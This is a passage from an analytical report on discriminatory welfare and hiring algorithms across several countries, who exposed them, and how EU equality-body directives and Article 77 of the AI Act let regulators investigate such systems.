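It concluded that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They were Morrison; Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services; Catherine Halbert, a senior Social Services official; and Annette Musolino, Human Services' chief lawyer. Morrison's case concerned the Cabinet approval in 2015, and Musolino's concerned her advice on whether the scheme was lawful.

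The result for Halbert differs most plainly from the royal commission's view. Holmes had found that she knowingly engaged in conduct that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman, or had that effect. That wording covers conduct that misled unintentionally, while both corruption findings rest on intentional deception. The anti-corruption commission also required stronger evidence for more serious allegations, and it questioned the six again. If careless or timid officials counted as corrupt, the label would mean very little. A critic could object that Robodebt depended on many people not asking obvious questions, and that a test of individual intent clears most of them, but that is an argument for better discipline and management.

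Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on these findings. The commission could compel people to answer, but key admissions it obtained are not admissible in a criminal trial. The remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, so the commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Without the power to compel answers, it might have had too little evidence even for its own findings.

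The commission made no recommendations because, it said, the government had already implemented Holmes's reforms to budget proposals and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. It was examining the conduct of six people, not the whole scheme, so it had no strong reason to comment on automated decisions. Its confidence in the reforms is harder to accept, because Wilson deliberately misled the Ombudsman and the new duty to assist carries no penalty.

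## 2022 to 2026: welfare algorithms elsewhere and who exposed them

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair may not have been exceptional failures. Between 2022 and 2026, critics also challenged welfare algorithms in France, Sweden, Denmark, Britain and South Africa, and at a second Dutch agency. Journalists and campaigners brought most of these cases to public attention. In several, an official body had warned about the system years earlier, to little effect.

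### Dutch student grants

A Dutch student who lives away from home gets a larger grant than one who lives with their parents. From 2012 to 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to find students who might have falsely claimed to have moved out, and sent inspectors to visit some of them. The profile gave higher risk scores to younger students, students on vocational courses and those living near their parents.

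The profile did not include origin. But students from migrant families more often take vocational courses, and some move in with relatives who live near their parents, so these criteria could act as proxies for origin.

In June 2023 the broadcaster NOS, the investigative platform Investico and two other publications reported that DUO's checks mainly affected students with a migration background. DUO did not record ethnic origin, so the journalists asked lawyers who had defended accused students about their clients. About 97 per cent of them had a migration background.

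The lawyers' clients were not a random sample of the students DUO had accused, and students from migrant families may have been more likely to hire a lawyer. But that could hardly explain why 97 per cent of the clients had a migration background. If a quarter of the accused students had a migration background, those students would have had to be about a hundred times as likely as the others to hire one of these lawyers. The survey was therefore good evidence that DUO disproportionately accused students with a migration background, though it could not separate the effect of the profile from that of the inspectors.

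The accounting firm PwC then examined the checks, and in March 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination. In November, 17 months after the first news reports, the data protection authority also found that the method had discriminated, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. In the childcare affair, the data protection authority alone had taken 39 months to go from a tip to a finding.

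According to *Commission*, an article on Delta, the Delft university news site, DUO is developing a new system to select students, and the education minister, Rianne Letschert, has confirmed that it will be independently audited before use.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) had tried to prevent such cases with a framework for judging risk profiles, *Discriminatie door risicoprofielen*, published in November 2021. DUO had by then used its profile for nine years, and it kept using it for more than a year afterwards. On 29 June 2023, days after the news reports, the Institute called for a legal duty to tell people about government algorithms and explain them. It issued a new framework in January 2025, as the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties told parliament. An agency can follow a framework only if it suspects a problem,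 and DUO's criteria looked harmless to the people who had chosen them.

### A French score for every household

Every month, France's family benefits agency, CNAF, gives each household that receives its benefits a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the risk of an overpayment. About 32 million people live in these households. A high score can lead to a check of the household's papers and bank accounts, or to a home visit.

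The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked for the source code. CNAF withheld the version in use, arguing that fraudsters could exploit it, but released two earlier versions after the commission that rules on access to public documents backed the group. La Quadrature published its analysis in November 2023, and the newspaper Le Monde and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published theirs about a week later.

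The campaigners could use the code to invent households and compare their scores. Having a low income, being unemployed, receiving the minimum income benefit and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised the score. So did working while receiving the allowance for disabled adults.

Part of this can be explained without prejudice. The minimum income benefit depends on earnings that recipients must declare every three months, so their files probably contain more errors than those of a family on a steady salary. A model that predicts errors will then score poor families higher. CNAF could defend the model on this ground, but a court would still have to decide whether finding more errors justifies the extra intrusion into poor families' lives.

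The code gives the weight of each characteristic, but not how often CNAF checked disabled people or lone parents compared with others. Investigators would need the agency's records for that, and French public bodies do not normally record ethnic origin. The French campaigners therefore had good evidence of how the score worked but little evidence of its effects, while the Dutch journalists had the reverse.

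In October 2024 fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature and Amnesty International, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to rule the algorithm unlawful under data protection and discrimination law.

In a 2017 report, six years before La Quadrature published the code, the Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman and equality body, warned that the way agencies targeted fraud checks could discriminate. It issued another report, on algorithms in public services, in November 2024. The Défenseur can demand documents from public bodies, so it was better placed than La Quadrature to obtain the model, but the public learned how the score worked from La Quadrature.

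### Sweden's inspectorate and its data

Swedish parents can claim a benefit when they stay home with a sick child. Since about 2013, the Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, has used a machine learning model to score these claims for risk and has passed high-scoring ones to fraud investigators. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation of the model in November 2024.

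The agency refused to release details of the model, so the journalists obtained data from the government inspectorate that supervises social insurance, which had examined the model several years earlier. The data covered about 6,000 people whom the agency had selected in 2017. The journalists found that the model selected women, people of foreign background, low earners and people without a university degree more often than others.

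They also found that, among people who had claimed correctly, members of these groups were more likely to be investigated. This comparison leaves out everyone who made an error, which answers the objection that a group is checked more because it makes more errors. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could not make that argument in its childcare study because it counted selections without knowing whether each one was justified.

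The inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally. Försäkringskassan rejected the analysis and kept the model. In 2020 a former data protection officer of the agency warned that the operation breached the GDPR, but it continued. In 2024 the agency maintained that the system complied with Swedish law and that anyone entitled to the benefit would still receive it. That last point is true, but an innocent parent could have to wait for the money while an investigator examined the claim.

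Sweden's equality body, the Equality Ombudsman, does not appear in this account. A public inspectorate had collected the evidence of unequal treatment and published its conclusion, so the Ombudsman could start an inquiry without any technical skill by reading the inspectorate's report and asking for the data.

### Denmark's closed models

Amnesty International examined Denmark's benefit fraud models in *Coded Injustice*, published in November 2024. Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays out most Danish benefits, used up to 60 models to select people for investigation. One, called Really Single, estimated whether people who claimed benefits as single parents or single pensioners lived with a partner. Another, Model Abroad, was used to find people with strong ties to other countries, and it counted ties to countries outside the European Economic Area as a sign of risk.

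Amnesty interviewed benefit recipients and obtained documents through freedom of information requests, though many were heavily redacted. The authority refused to provide the data Amnesty needed to compare groups, or to accept a joint audit. Amnesty therefore could not measure any disparity and based its argument on the design of the models. The argument is persuasive for Model Abroad, which was designed to identify foreign ties. It is weaker for Really Single. Amnesty suggested that this model would flag people whose households differ from the Danish norm, such as multigenerational families, but proving that would require figures. The authority rejected Amnesty's conclusions.

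The Danish Institute for Human Rights, both a national human rights institution and an equality body, did not lead this inquiry either. A request from a public body would have been harder to refuse than one from a campaign group.

### Britain's benefits department and its councils

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. In July 2023 the National Audit Office reported that the DWP had limited ability to test such models for unfair effects, partly because many claimants don't answer optional questions about their background.

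The DWP nevertheless completed a fairness analysis in February 2024, which found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department did not publish the analysis. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it through a freedom of information request, and The Guardian reported it in December 2024.

The finding reveals little about the size of the differences because, as in the Dutch childcare study, even small ones can be statistically significant when the numbers are this large. Readers of the released version could not work out which age groups or nationalities fared worse, or by how much. The analysis also left out race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. The DWP answered that an official always makes the final decision and that continued use was reasonable and proportionate. But a claimant whom the model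 has flagged still has to wait for that decision, and people who ask for an advance usually need the money at once.

Some councils bought software that scores housing benefit applications for fraud risk. In July 2021 the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported that councils had secretly scored about 540,000 applicants. In September 2022 the Equality and Human Rights Commission announced that from October it would work with about 30 local authorities to understand how they used AI in services such as benefits (*Equality watchdog takes action to address discrimination in use of artificial intelligence*). It cited concerns that automated systems were wrongly flagging certain families as a fraud risk, and promised initial findings early in 2023.

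This was unusual for an equality body because the EHRC did not wait for a complaint about a particular system. But its approach was mild. It planned to monitor whether councils met the public sector equality duty, which requires them to consider how their work affects people with protected characteristics. A council can meet much of that duty by writing a careful assessment before it buys the software. In its announcement, the EHRC did not commit to measuring whom any council's software selected or to naming councils that failed.

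The EHRC published guidance for public bodies on the day of the announcement, before its work with the councils began. The project does not seem to have led to a public finding against any named council. It may have persuaded some councils to test or drop a system, but if so, the applicants whom the software had wrongly flagged would not know. The EHRC opened a formal investigation of the DWP in May 2024, but it concerned the treatment of disabled people in health assessments, not the fraud model.

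### South Africa's income test

The Social Relief of Distress grant, which South Africa introduced during the pandemic, goes to working-age adults with almost no income. People can apply only online. An automated system then checks their details against official databases and bank records and refuses anyone whose income appears to exceed R624 a month.

This is a fixed rule, and its fault resembles Robodebt's, because both systems treated a convenient figure as a person's income. Suppose a woman's sister transfers R700 to her to buy groceries for both households. The system counts the money as income above the limit, and the woman loses the grant although she has earned nothing.

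Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, went to court. On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that several of the grant's regulations were unconstitutional and that automation had unfairly excluded eligible people (Wits University, *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants*, 2026). The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

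Wits University does not list the South African Human Rights Commission, the national human rights institution, among the participants. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, joined the appeal as a friend of the court, which allowed it to offer expertise without taking a side. A human rights commission could have filled that role with more authority.

Dutch privacy groups, a trade union federation and several individuals had won a comparable case in 2020 against SyRI, a government system that combined people's records from many agencies to find potential welfare fraudsters. According to DutchNews.nl (2020), the court held that SyRI conflicted with the right to private life and could lead to discrimination. The claimants did not need data on outcomes, because a court can rule on the right to private life from a system's design. That made the case easier to win, but the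 ruling could not identify anyone SyRI had harmed.

### Who raised the first alarm

The table covers these systems and the two scandals, and separates the first known warning from the publicity that followed.

| System | First known alarm | Wide publicity | Part played by a rights institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare risk model | April 2017, tip to the data protection authority | Newspaper and television reports from late 2018 | Equality body's statistical study, 2022 |
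| Robodebt | Late 2014, government lawyers | Newspaper reports, December 2016 | Ombudsman's inquiry, 2017 |
| Dutch student grants | June 2023, journalists | The same reports | Equality body's general frameworks, 2021 and 2025 |
| French family benefits score | 2017, Défenseur des droits | Campaigners' analysis of the code, November 2023 | Gave the first alarm; second report in 2024 |
| Swedish sick-child benefit model | 2018, social insurance inspectorate | Journalists' investigation, November 2024 | None known |
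| Danish fraud models | November 2024, Amnesty International | The same report | None known |
| British Universal Credit advances model | July 2023, National Audit Office | Charity's information request, December 2024 | EHRC investigated a different part of the DWP's work |
| British councils' scoring software | July 2021, Big Brother Watch | The same report | EHRC project with about 30 councils, from 2022 |
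| South African grant checks | Campaigners' lawsuit | High Court ruling, January 2025 | None known |

A rights institution was the first to raise concerns in only one of the nine cases, and it gave only a general warning about how agencies chose whom to check. Government lawyers, an inspectorate and auditors were first in three others. Official bodies were therefore first about as often as journalists and campaigners. But in all four cases the agency was still using the system when the press or campaigners took it up, which in Sweden was six years after the inspectorate's report.

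The inspectorate and the auditors could publish their doubts, but they could not stop the agency or compensate anyone. An equality body can follow up such a report by demanding the data, opening an investigation or going to court. The official warnings in Sweden and Britain were public, but nobody with those powers seems to have followed them up before the press did.

### The cases nobody hears about

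The table may overstate the role of journalists and campaigners, because it contains only systems that became public. Newspapers publish what they find, but an ombudsman or auditor may settle a problem with a letter to the agency. Suppose that journalists and official bodies each discover ten harmful systems. The journalists publish all ten, while the official bodies get eight corrected in private and publish the other two. Journalists would then account for ten of the twelve published cases, although both groups had found the same number.

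Rotterdam's municipal audit office criticised the city's welfare fraud model for its risk of bias in 2021, and the city stopped using it that year. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine Wired obtained the model and its training data and published a much more damaging analysis in 2023, when the model was no longer in use. Amsterdam tested a similar model in a pilot, found that it still treated groups unequally after developers tried to correct it, and abandoned it in 2023.

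Outside welfare, the Dutch probation service used a tool to estimate the risk of reoffending. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), government inspectors found that staff had worked with swapped formulas since 2018, and that the tool relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. In most cases it had underestimated the risk. The service stopped using it. Complaints would not have exposed this error, because people who receive too low a score have no reason to object.

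Rights institutions tend to announce their successes, though, so there is reason to doubt that they have many hidden ones. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued a press release when a student had only raised a presumption of discrimination, and the EHRC publicised the Uber Eats courier's settlement. Their unseen influence is more likely to lie in advice and informal pressure, as in the EHRC's project with the councils.

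A private correction also does little for people the system has already harmed. The Dutch tax office dropped nationality from its childcare model in October 2018 without telling parents, who received nothing for it until much later. DUO's students got their money back after the press had reported on the checks. Publicity is therefore part of the remedy, and an institution that avoids it to keep an agency cooperative may leave victims without compensation.

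The selection of cases is also skewed. A handful of organisations chose these systems, often because they already suspected them, in countries where information laws gave them some chance of success. Lighthouse Reports worked on the Rotterdam, French and Swedish investigations, and Amnesty worked on several of the others. Countries missing from the table may have better algorithms, or just fewer people investigating them. The nine cases show that the two scandals were not isolated, but as with complaints to equality bodies, it would take a random sample to find out how many systems discriminate.

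Random selection needs a complete list of algorithms, and even the Netherlands does not have one. Registration in its national algorithm register is often voluntary, and agencies classify their own systems. In 2025 agencies had rated only 13 of 370 registered algorithms as high-risk, and the foundation Algorithm Audit disputed those ratings, according to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme's *Principes voor profilering* (2026).

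### The Dutch call for a halt

That report came from the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, a temporary advisory body that the Netherlands set up in 2022, partly because of the childcare affair. On 7 May 2026 it asked the government to stop all current and planned data-driven profiling, by which it meant selecting or classifying citizens by characteristics or behaviour inferred from data. It said agencies should instead check people at random or check everyone.

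The commission recommended a halt with no restart date. An agency that wanted to resume would first have to prove that its profile was necessary, proportionate and free of direct and indirect discrimination. Press coverage, such as NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026), presented the recommendation less strictly, as a temporary halt until safeguards were in place. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a complete ban, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026).

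The commission argues that agencies justify profiling by its efficiency but often have no evidence for it, especially in comparison with random checks. DUO, for instance, had not properly examined the alternatives. To illustrate the comparison, suppose 5 per cent of 10,000 grants are wrong. A thousand random checks would find about 50 of the 500 wrong grants. If a model finds 100 with the same number of checks, the agency would need 2,000 random checks to match it, and it can weigh the cost of the extra thousand against the harm of unequal selection. If the model finds 55, it saves only about 100 checks, so there is little efficiency gain to weigh against that harm. An agency that never checks at random cannot tell how much better its model is than random selection.

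In 2024, Big Brother Watch obtained data on a model the UK Department for Work and Pensions used to flag housing benefit claims. About two thirds of the claims it marked as high-risk over three years were legitimate, so some 200,000 people faced a needless review. Judging whether the model was useful also requires knowing how many errors random checks would have found.

The commission also doubts that catching more offenders is the right measure of success, because enforcement aims to make people follow the rules. If one group learns that the profile seldom selects people like them, they may break the rules more often, and overall compliance could fall. The commission calls this a theoretical possibility and offers no evidence that it has happened in Dutch welfare.

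Its most original argument is that disparities can add up across agencies, even though each agency, assessing only its own profile, may reasonably conclude that the disparity is small. Suppose five agencies each check 10 per cent of families from one group every year and 5 per cent of other families, independently of one another. About 41 per cent of families in the first group will then face at least one check a year, compared with 23 per cent of the others. If the agencies use similar criteria, they will tend to select the same families, so fewer families will be checked, but those families will face several checks. No single agency can see either pattern in its own records. The commission therefore wants a central supervisor to test profiles before agencies use them and to monitor this accumulation.

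The case for halting all profiling is less convincing than the case for testing it. The commission's evidence that profiling often discriminates comes mostly from exposed scandals, which are a poor guide to how common the problem is. A halt also would not remove human suspicion. In the childcare affair, the widest gap between parents of foreign and Dutch descent arose in the work of the fraud team, whose investigations started from tips, not in the risk-scoring model. The commission's fallback position avoids these weaknesses because it would place the burden of proof on each agency, however common discrimination is.

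### The government's reply

The government had not answered the recommendation by the autumn. When the commission published its final report on 8 June, the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, urged public bodies to volunteer for the "discrimination test", which the commission had devised to help organisations find risks in their own work, according to Nieuws.nl's *Heerma roept overheden op tot discriminatietoets* (2026). In the report, the commission complained that the government had not done enough with the advice it had given earlier, according to NL Times' *State commission* (2026).

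Two days later the MP Beckerman asked the Tweede Kamer to call on the government to carry out the profiling recommendations (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). In a letter sent to parliament with both reports on 2 July, the minister said that the cabinet would respond to the recommendations as part of its reply to the final report, but that he could not yet say in what form or when (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties). The Eerste Kamer received the same reports from the ministry on 10 July. On 14 October, five months after the call for a halt, the minister was still writing to MPs about the planning of the reply (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026*, 2026).

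Senators who met former members of the commission in September mainly wanted to know what had become of its recommendations, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme* (2026). Mirko Noordegraaf, the former vice-chair, told them that organisations do change their policies and processes after a discrimination test. His account supports the idea that useful corrections happen out of sight. He also thought the test should be somewhat more compulsory.

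The minister does not plan to make the test compulsory. A team at ICTU, a foundation that runs digital projects for the government, will help organisations carry it out over the next four years. The ministry has budgeted €4.3 million for this up to 2030, about 7 per cent of what the government set aside to repay DUO's students. The tax office would probably not have volunteered in 2013, because a voluntary test will appeal most to agencies that already take discrimination seriously.

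The bill to extend the General Equal Treatment Act to government decisions has also been delayed. In a July letter, the minister moved the consultation on the draft from after the summer of 2026 to the first half of 2027.

In July 2026 the Dutch standards institute, NEN, published a technical standard with methods for testing profiling algorithms for discrimination, according to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026). The draft that the commission saw called for an independent test before an agency starts using such an algorithm. The commission wanted a central supervisor to carry out that test, but the government has not yet appointed one.

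## 2024 to 2026: new powers, staff and technical skill

EU lawmakers gave equality bodies two new tools in 2024. Two directives set minimum standards for the bodies, including a right to investigate. Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain the documents that makers and users of AI systems have to keep. Neither tool was fully in effect by December 2026, because most member states had missed the deadline for putting the directives into national law, and the duty to keep the most useful documents does not start until December 2027.

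### What the 2024 directives require

The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 obliged every member state to have an equality body but guaranteed it few powers. *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024) replaces those provisions. It covers discrimination based on ethnic origin; on sex in social security and in goods and services; and on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work. Directive 2024/1500, adopted a week later, sets the same standards for equality between women and men at work.

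The directive requires states to give each equality body the staff, technology and money it needs to perform all its tasks effectively. It sets no amount, and the money still comes through the national budget. The preamble calls for stable funding over several years, and for staff and technology that let a body assess whether automated systems comply with discrimination law. But a preamble only guides interpretation, so an equality body that wants a data analyst would have to persuade its finance ministry that it cannot do its work without one.

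States must let the equality body inquire into possible discrimination, with "effective rights to access information and documents". According to the preamble, it should be able to do so without a complaint. A state may instead give the power to another authority, which then only has to share its results on request. It may also forbid an inquiry while a court is hearing the same case. Under such a rule, an equality body might have had to wait 29 months, until the Uber Eats courier's claim ended, before investigating the face checks, unless an inquiry covering all couriers counted as a different case.

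After an inquiry, the body must be able to publish a reasoned conclusion, and each state decides whether that conclusion is binding. Where appropriate, it must include specific measures to repair the harm and prevent it from happening again. States must also ensure follow-up on non-binding opinions, such as a duty to report back. If France had imposed that duty in 2025, Meta would have had to explain what it had done about its job adverts, but it could still have refused to change them.

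The directive requires states to let every equality body submit observations in court. States must also grant at least one of three rights: to sue on behalf of victims, to support a victim's own case, or to sue in the body's own name. The choice matters a great deal for algorithms, because women who were never shown a job advert don't know that they missed it. The equality body then has nobody to represent or support, so it needs the right to sue in its own name. The EU's Court of Justice has held that discrimination can exist without an identified victim, but a state can comply with the directive without letting its equality body bring such a case.

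The directives do not widen what counts as discrimination, so a body with every new power may still be unable to act when people are treated unfairly because of their nationality or poverty. The directives also set only minimum standards, and Equinet's *Understanding the New EU Directives on Standards for Equality Bodies* (2024) urges governments to go further.

### Late states and the 2026 indicators

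Member states had until 19 June 2026 to put both directives into national law. Twenty-two of the 27 had not reported complete legislation by then, according to the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*. The Commission sent each a letter of formal notice with two months to reply. The five that received no letter were Bulgaria, Italy, Latvia, Slovenia and Sweden. If a state still does not comply, the Commission can send a formal opinion and then go to the Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties. Most such cases end before they reach the Court, according to *The EU takes legal action against Member States* by ENIL, a European network of disabled people.

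The letters concern missing legislation, so the list of late states is a poor guide to which equality bodies can or do investigate algorithms. It includes Finland, France and the Netherlands, whose equality bodies could already demand documents. Sweden is not on the list, yet there is no known inquiry by its Equality Ombudsman into the sick-child benefit model.

The European Commission will measure that separately, using the 24 indicators in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1196* (2026), adopted two weeks before the deadline. Four describe how each country has set up its equality bodies, including their powers. Sixteen cover what the bodies did, with figures for annual budget, employees, complaints, inquiries, opinions and court cases. For the last four, the bodies themselves report on matters such as whether they have adequate resources and can get the documents they need.

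Comparing the list of powers with the number of inquiries would reveal unused powers, such as the compulsory notices that the Australian Ombudsman's office never used. But states do not have to send data until 19 June 2031, and then only every five years. None of the 24 indicators is specific to automated systems, although a body could report a lack of technical staff under the one on resources. The directive's preamble also rules out using the indicators to rank countries or make recommendations to particular states.

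### How Article 77 works

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, welfare benefits, credit scoring and policing, and Annex I covers AI in products such as medical devices and toys. Makers mostly check their own compliance. Mittelstadt (2024), in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a handbook written for Equinet, considers this weaker than an outside assessment, so it is more important that equality bodies can read the makers' paperwork.

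Only public bodies that supervise or enforce EU fundamental rights law, including the ban on discrimination, can use Article 77. Each government had to publish a list of its eligible bodies by 2 November 2024. Ireland named nine. Bodies left off the list cannot use the power, and neither can the campaign groups and journalists who brought most of the recent welfare cases to public attention.

A listed body can request any information or documentation created or kept under the Act if it needs this for its work. According to Mittelstadt, this includes technical documentation, assessments of a system's effect on fundamental rights, monitoring data collected after a system goes on sale, and reports of serious incidents. The request goes to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The authority must provide access without undue delay and, if necessary, obtain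 the material from the system's maker or the organisation that uses it.

If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has broken fundamental rights law, the equality body can send the authority a reasoned request to test a high-risk system. The authority must then organise a technical test within a reasonable time, with the equality body closely involved. Article 77 does not set a deadline in days or specify who pays for the test.

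Under a separate provision, Article 79, if a system proves faulty, the authority must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Mittelstadt regards this as perhaps the strongest enforcement route open to equality bodies, although the order comes from the authority and does not compensate anyone.

Agencies can also dispute whether their software is AI at all, and Shrishak and Pénicaud (2025) expect some to do so. Their guide for equality bodies, *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination*, was published by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The guide urges equality bodies to apply the Act's definition whatever technique a system uses, and not to require that the system keeps learning after release. This reading would cover most risk-scoring models, though probably not fixed-rule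 systems such as Robodebt.

### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The table compares the two versions of Article 77, both of which appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*.

| | 2024 version | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
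| Where the request goes | Not stated; the body had to inform the market surveillance authority | To the market surveillance authority |
| Material covered | Documentation | Information and documentation |
| Systems covered | High-risk uses in Annex III | No such limit |
| Authority's duty to provide access | None stated | Without undue delay, if necessary by asking the maker or user |
| Format | Accessible | Accessible, electronic and machine-readable |
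| Testing | High-risk systems, on a reasoned request | Unchanged |

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine digital and human rights organisations, lists Article 77 among the safeguards that the amendment weakened or complicated. The change is a concern because a slow or unwilling authority can now hold up every request. Some national authorities are also new, and one recital in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* cites the late creation of national supervision as a reason for amending the Act.

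The new route also helps small equality bodies, which would struggle to get documents from a software company in another country. The market surveillance authority must now try on their behalf. Equality bodies also keep their other legal powers, so they can still write directly to an employer or a welfare agency. Even before the amendment, Mittelstadt advised them to send their requests to the authority. If the authority has enough staff to answer, the change probably helps bodies whose own powers are weak and makes little difference to those that can already demand documents.

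Dropping the Annex III limit could matter for systems that makers have exempted from the high-risk rules. A maker may decide for itself that a system used in a high-risk area, such as recruitment, is not high-risk. It still has to register the system in a public EU database, but EDRi points out that it no longer has to state there why it exempted the system or in which countries the system is on sale. An equality body can now ask the authority for the maker's reasoning, but it first has to learn from another source that the system is in use in its country.

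### The delay to the duties behind the documents

Article 77 gives access only to documents that already exist. Separate duties on high-risk systems require makers to write technical documentation, and the amendment postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Until these duties start, an equality body that sends a valid request may receive almost nothing.

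Systems already on sale before those dates are a bigger gap. EDRi explains that they may escape the high-risk duties unless their makers substantially modify them. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified.

Suppose a hiring tool has been on sale since 2025 and a rejected applicant complains in January 2027. If the employer is a private company, the maker may never have to produce the documentation. If the employer is a city council, the maker and the council have until August 2030, 43 months after the complaint. The documentation must exist from the start only for tools first sold after 2 December 2027.

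The delay has a reasonable justification, because the technical standards for testing and documenting systems were late, and without them each company would have done this differently. EDRi argues that lawmakers could have provided guidance and money instead, and that companies now have a reason to launch products before the deadline. The exemption for existing systems is harder to justify because it has no end date for private users. Employers and banks keep software for years, so many of the complaints of the late 2020s will concern tools that were on sale before December 2027.

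An equality body could instead try asking for a test, which it can do when the documentation is insufficient to show whether someone has broken fundamental rights law. Documentation that does not exist is surely insufficient, and the ban on discrimination already applies, whenever the AI Act's own duties begin. But the authority could reply that testing covers only high-risk systems and that the high-risk rules are not yet in force. Article 77 does not settle this question.

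### Following a complaint about a hiring tool

Suppose a woman applies for an accounting job after a year's maternity leave. She receives a rejection at two in the morning, nine minutes after sending her CV, and complains to an equality body. To see what the new system could do for her, suppose also that the screening tool went on sale in 2028, when all the duties apply.

Caseworkers now have a method for recognising that a case may involve AI, investigating it and deciding on a remedy, according to the Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* (2026). The equality bodies of Belgium, Finland and Portugal took part in the project that produced the method, and staff from several countries tried out a draft in Brussels on 15 April 2026. The finished version is available in six languages, according to the Council of Europe's *Upholding equality and non-discrimination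 by Equality bodies*.

In this case, the time of the email is the clue. Nobody reads CVs at two in the morning, so the caseworker asks the employer whether software rejected the woman, what it is called and who made it. The caseworker then asks the market surveillance authority for the documents. Mittelstadt describes what they should contain:

| Document | What the caseworker would look for |
|---|---|
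| General description | The tool's purpose, and whether its maker expected it to be less accurate for some groups |
| Datasheet | Where the training data came from, which groups are missing, and known proxies |
| Model card | Results by group, including combinations such as older women |
| Risk management file | Which kinds of bias the maker considered, and what it did about them |
| Monitoring data and incident reports | Whether the same problem has come up elsewhere |

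The handbook uses a very similar tool as an example. Its model has learned to associate career breaks and short contracts with poor job performance, so it gives lower scores to people who took parental leave, even though no one entered sex or parenthood as a criterion. The datasheet might reveal the cause, such as training data from a company where few people who had taken leave were later promoted.

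### What the bias figures can show

Suppose 500 women and 500 men applied for jobs through the tool. Two hundred of the women and 20 of the men had taken a career break. The tool invited 5 per cent of the people with a break to an interview and 30 per cent of everyone else. It therefore invited 100 women and 145 men. The documents could describe these results in several ways, all of them correct:

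| Comparison | Women | Men | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, all applicants | 80% | 71% | 1.6 |
| Rejected, among those with a career break | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Rejected, among those without one | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| Had a career break | 40% | 4% | 16 |

A maker who reports only the two middle rows can truthfully say that women and men with the same career history get the same result. The difference in the first row is well below the odds ratio of 3 that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used as its cut-off in the childcare study. The last row is the most useful for a claim of indirect discrimination, because it shows that the tool penalises career breaks, which ten times as many women as men have. The employer would then have to show that a career break predicts poor work and that no fairer method would do.

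Most makers' documents will probably not include the last row unless a standard requires it. Mittelstadt expects the standards to describe how to measure bias but not to determine which differences are unlawful. Makers play the leading role in the organisations that write the standards. The handbook also warns that the Act does not define bias and that makers set their own expected level of accuracy. If a maker declares in advance that its tool works badly for a small group, the tool could cause serious harm while performing exactly as documented.

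The documents will lack other evidence. The maker's figures come from its own test data, not from the people who applied to this employer. To find out how many applicants were women with career breaks, the equality body needs the employer's recruitment records. The employer does not keep those records under the AI Act, so Article 77 probably does not cover them, and the body has to rely on its ordinary powers. The documents also do not explain why the tool rejected this woman, who might have lacked a required qualification.

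If she had suspected ethnic discrimination, the employer would probably hold no data on ethnicity. Before the amendment, only makers of high-risk systems could use the Act's exception for processing sensitive data to find and correct bias. The *47 recitals* explain that makers and users of other AI systems now can too, if it is strictly necessary and they apply safeguards. EDRi worries that this will make the use of sensitive data routine. The change may help equality bodies indirectly, because more companies can run the comparison, but no company has to. The exception does not cover equality bodies, so they need a basis in national law. Under Directive 2024/1499, states should provide one, with safeguards, wherever the bodies' work requires such data.

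The equality body could fill some of these gaps by asking the market surveillance authority to test the tool on 200 pairs of CVs, identical except that one in each pair has a 12-month break. If the tool scored the CV with the break lower in 180 pairs, there would be little doubt that the break itself lowered the score. The applicant who applied twice to iTutorGroup under different birth dates ran much the same test with a single pair. Such a test needs no personal data, but it shows only how the tool works and not how many women it affected.

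Remedies would have to come from several bodies. The equality body could recommend that the employer reconsider everyone with a career break, and the authority could order the maker to correct the tool. Usually only a court could order compensation for the woman, and she would need to show that she had a real chance of getting the job.

### Caseloads and staff

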